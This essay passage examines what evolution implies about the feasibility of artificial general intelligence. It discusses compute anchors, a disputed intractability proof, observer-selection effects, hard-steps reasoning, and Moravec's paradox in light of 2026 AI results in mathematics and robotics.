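All of these estimates could also be far higher than what engineers need. Much of natural selection acted on arms races between parasites and immune systems rather than on intelligence, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could avoid both inefficiencies and also give simulated animals a graded series of intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom think such changes might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and they see no good way to tell which. A reduction of 15 powers of ten would bring Cotra's figure down to the size of present-day training runs. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to establish a limit.

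Experience since 2020 is more informative. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks back at Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s and now seems about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her assumption about how fast algorithms would improve. Computing power for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing the task requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The reply has a point about the evolution figure, since models trained with 10¹⁵ times less computing now do research mathematics.

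They can do so partly because they train on text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so they gain many of the results of evolution's search without repeating it. A machine therefore doesn't have to repeat evolution to learn any skill that people have written down or recorded well. The argument that it must still has some merit for skills that nobody can put into words, such as catching a ball.

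### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

A third argument would hold however much computing power was available. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that large cases can't be solved in practice. For example, if each extra bit of input doubles the work, an input of 300 bits takes about 10⁹⁰ steps.

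The proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, nearly ideal conditions. She can sample situations paired with the behaviour a person would show in them. From these samples she has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that responds to new situations acceptably at least slightly more often than a random choice would:

P(acceptable response) ≥ acceptable behaviours / all behaviours + ε.

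The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their size. Suppose that 2 out of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable and ε is 0.001. Dr Ingenia's program then passes if it is right 2.1 per cent of the time, and she doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt. If this task is intractable, producing a convincing artificial person must be too.

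To show that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a known hard problem. In that problem, someone receives samples of data with yes-or-no answers and must tell which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program can predict every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that no efficient method can do this if a standard and almost universally believed conjecture in computer science is true. But if Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, she could apply it to these samples. If it found a program that beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. Her method would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently, so it cannot exist if the conjecture is true.

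Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the step that applies her method to the other samples. Those samples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, while human behaviour follows one particular, highly structured pattern. Chess players' moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well without solving the hard problem, because it could still fail on that problem's samples. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

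Guerzhoy shows the size of the gap by replacing human behaviour in the proof with other tasks. The same proof would imply that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, though networks have done this since 2012. It would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Someone might repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms designed to be unpredictable, such as ciphers. No machine can learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret, random key. Guerzhoy answers that this failure is not interesting, and that another person without the key could not predict the output either. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and a machine may learn the pattern much more easily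 if it has access to the intermediate steps.

He does not claim to have proved the opposite. People may never find the biases a machine would need. However, every child learns to behave like a human being from a small genome and a limited number of examples, so at least one physical process can learn this pattern. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took a very long time to find the child's biases, but that makes the theorem once again an argument about how hard the biases are to find.

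Language models also predict what people will write far better than chance, which makes it hard to believe that the limit applies at the scale of ordinary human life. They are not a strict counterexample, because the theorem concerns how the work grows as situations become ever more complicated, and a few machines of a particular size can't show that.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) argues on other grounds that artificial general intelligence is impossible. It claims that such intelligence would require a model of systems, such as the brain, that mathematics cannot adequately describe. It considers the objection that brains are physical and that a computer can in principle compute anything a physical system does. A simpler objection is that evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and engineers trained networks to do mathematics without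 a model of how mathematicians think.

### What does evolution's success prove?

Evolution is also the main evidence on the optimists' side. In 1976, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued that brains show intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight or miracles, people can probably produce it too, and before long.

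This is a good argument that intelligence is physically possible. But we have to assume that evolution's success was not a fluke before we can conclude that intelligence is not extremely hard to find, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that we are badly placed to judge whether it was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because planets where it failed would have nobody to notice.

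Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence favours tails 100 to 1, because tails creates more people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

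Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours worlds in which intelligence evolves easily, because they contain many more observers. Starting from even odds, it makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence was a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ fluke. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust a rule that settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we have to look at other features of the evolutionary record.

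Considerable intelligence evolved independently several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses remember, use tools and signal to each other by sight. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Any observer must come from a lineage that evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was, but we could have existed without clever molluscs and birds. Their intelligence therefore makes it unlikely that the path from the first nervous systems to clever animals was extremely hard. This argument doesn't apply to the steps leading to the first neurons, which all these animals inherited from a common ancestor, or to the path from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which evolution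 took only once.

The timing helps with the last part. Imagine that intelligence requires several hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that succeed, most therefore finish close to the deadline, and more steps push them closer. If Earth had 5.5 billion habitable years and 1.1 billion of them remain, we finished after 80 per cent of the time. With seven hard steps, only

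0.8⁷ ≈ 21 per cent

of successful planets would have finished so early, and with 20 steps only about 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

A single evolutionary step could still have been extremely improbable. But engineers don't need to repeat that step by chance, because they can study working brains and train machines on what brains have produced. Even if evolution would find a design on only one planet in a trillion, that rarity doesn't make the design harder to copy. The selection effect therefore weakens the case for evolving intelligence blindly inside a computer much more than the case for building it in some other way.

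### Constraints that machines do not share

The human brain is also unlikely to be the best possible learner. It runs on about 20 watts, supplied by food, and has to fit through the birth canal. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chip circuits switch billions of times a second. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence can require more energy and slow an animal's growth, and that in a dangerous environment the animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Selection therefore stopped at a brain whose benefits justified the resources it needed.

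Engineers can use more computation to train a model than a brain uses to learn. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Cotra used, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times that, though the figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Engineers can also train a model on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and its parameters don't have to fit in a genome.

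People can also copy software, edit it and run it on faster hardware, an advantage that Shulman puts first in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Every surgeon has to spend years learning surgery, but once a model has learned a skill, all its copies have it too. If 10,000 copies each work for a week without a break, they put in 1.68 million hours, or about 800 years of full-time work for one person. They will not achieve as much as 10,000 different people might, because they tend to have the same blind spots.

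These advantages mostly raise performance and do little for sample efficiency. Under the known scaling laws, even a network of unlimited size would need only about ten times less data. Some of the constraints on brains may even have made them better learners. A small genome favours general rules, and an animal with one short life has to learn as much as it can from each experience.

Machines also change faster than human brains. Selection shifts brain genes over hundreds of generations, while developers replace their models within months. Culture is a fairer comparison for AI than genes are, because engineers improve machines by passing on ideas. The speed of improvement doesn't show how far it can go, but machines that are behind people at some task today can go through a dozen more versions before human brains change noticeably.

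### Moravec's claim and the machines of 2026

Moravec expected some abilities to be much harder to automate than others. In a passage that Zador quotes from *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec describes the brain's systems for seeing and moving as the product of a billion years of experience, but he calls abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He believed abstract thought seems difficult only because we have not yet mastered it.

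Mathematics has turned out much as he predicted. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for larger tables, but the proofs show that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month that both proofs come with versions a computer can check. Machines thus went beyond what any human had achieved in a subject for which evolution had prepared neither humans nor machines. However, the models had learned from far more mathematics than any mathematician has read.

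*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to testing efficiency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding program carried out the work. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. This shows that a trained model can learn more from limited computing power than experts do, at least in this field. But the study didn't measure how many examples the model needs to learn, and the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of data, so the result is not evidence that a machine can learn from scratch with as little data as a child.

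Robots are less impressive. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

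Moravec would have expected this contrast with the proofs. A program that can settle a question mathematicians had not answered in over forty years still fails at about four in ten physical tasks. Even a 96 per cent success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts, or 20 in a shift of 500 parts, which few factories would accept from a worker.

The two robot results are hard to compare, though. One robot was simulated and ran on a model built mainly for other purposes, while the other was real, ran on models built for robots, and repeated one kind of job. The higher score suggests that movement is much easier for machines when the task is narrow and the model has suitable training, however long ago the skill evolved.

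Seeing is a problem for Moravec's explanation. It evolved about as long ago as moving, but neural networks learned to sort photographs well in the early 2010s, more than ten years before they proved major theorems. Sorting photographs is only a small part of seeing, but it was the part for which researchers had more than a million labelled examples. Mathematics also suits machines for reasons unrelated to its age. People have written it down for centuries, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and a failed attempt does little harm. Nobody has a comparable record of the forces in a person's fingers while they pack a box, and a robot that drops a part may break it.

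Moravec was largely right about which skills would be difficult for machines, but a skill's age may matter mainly because it affects the data available to learn from. We use skills that evolved long ago without being aware of how, so people never wrote instructions for them. Companies are now recording large amounts of robot and human movement. If missing data is the main obstacle, robots should catch up quickly as these collections grow. If robots still lag once they have as much useful practice data as language models have text, that would be much better evidence that evolution gave animals something machines don't yet have a substitute for.
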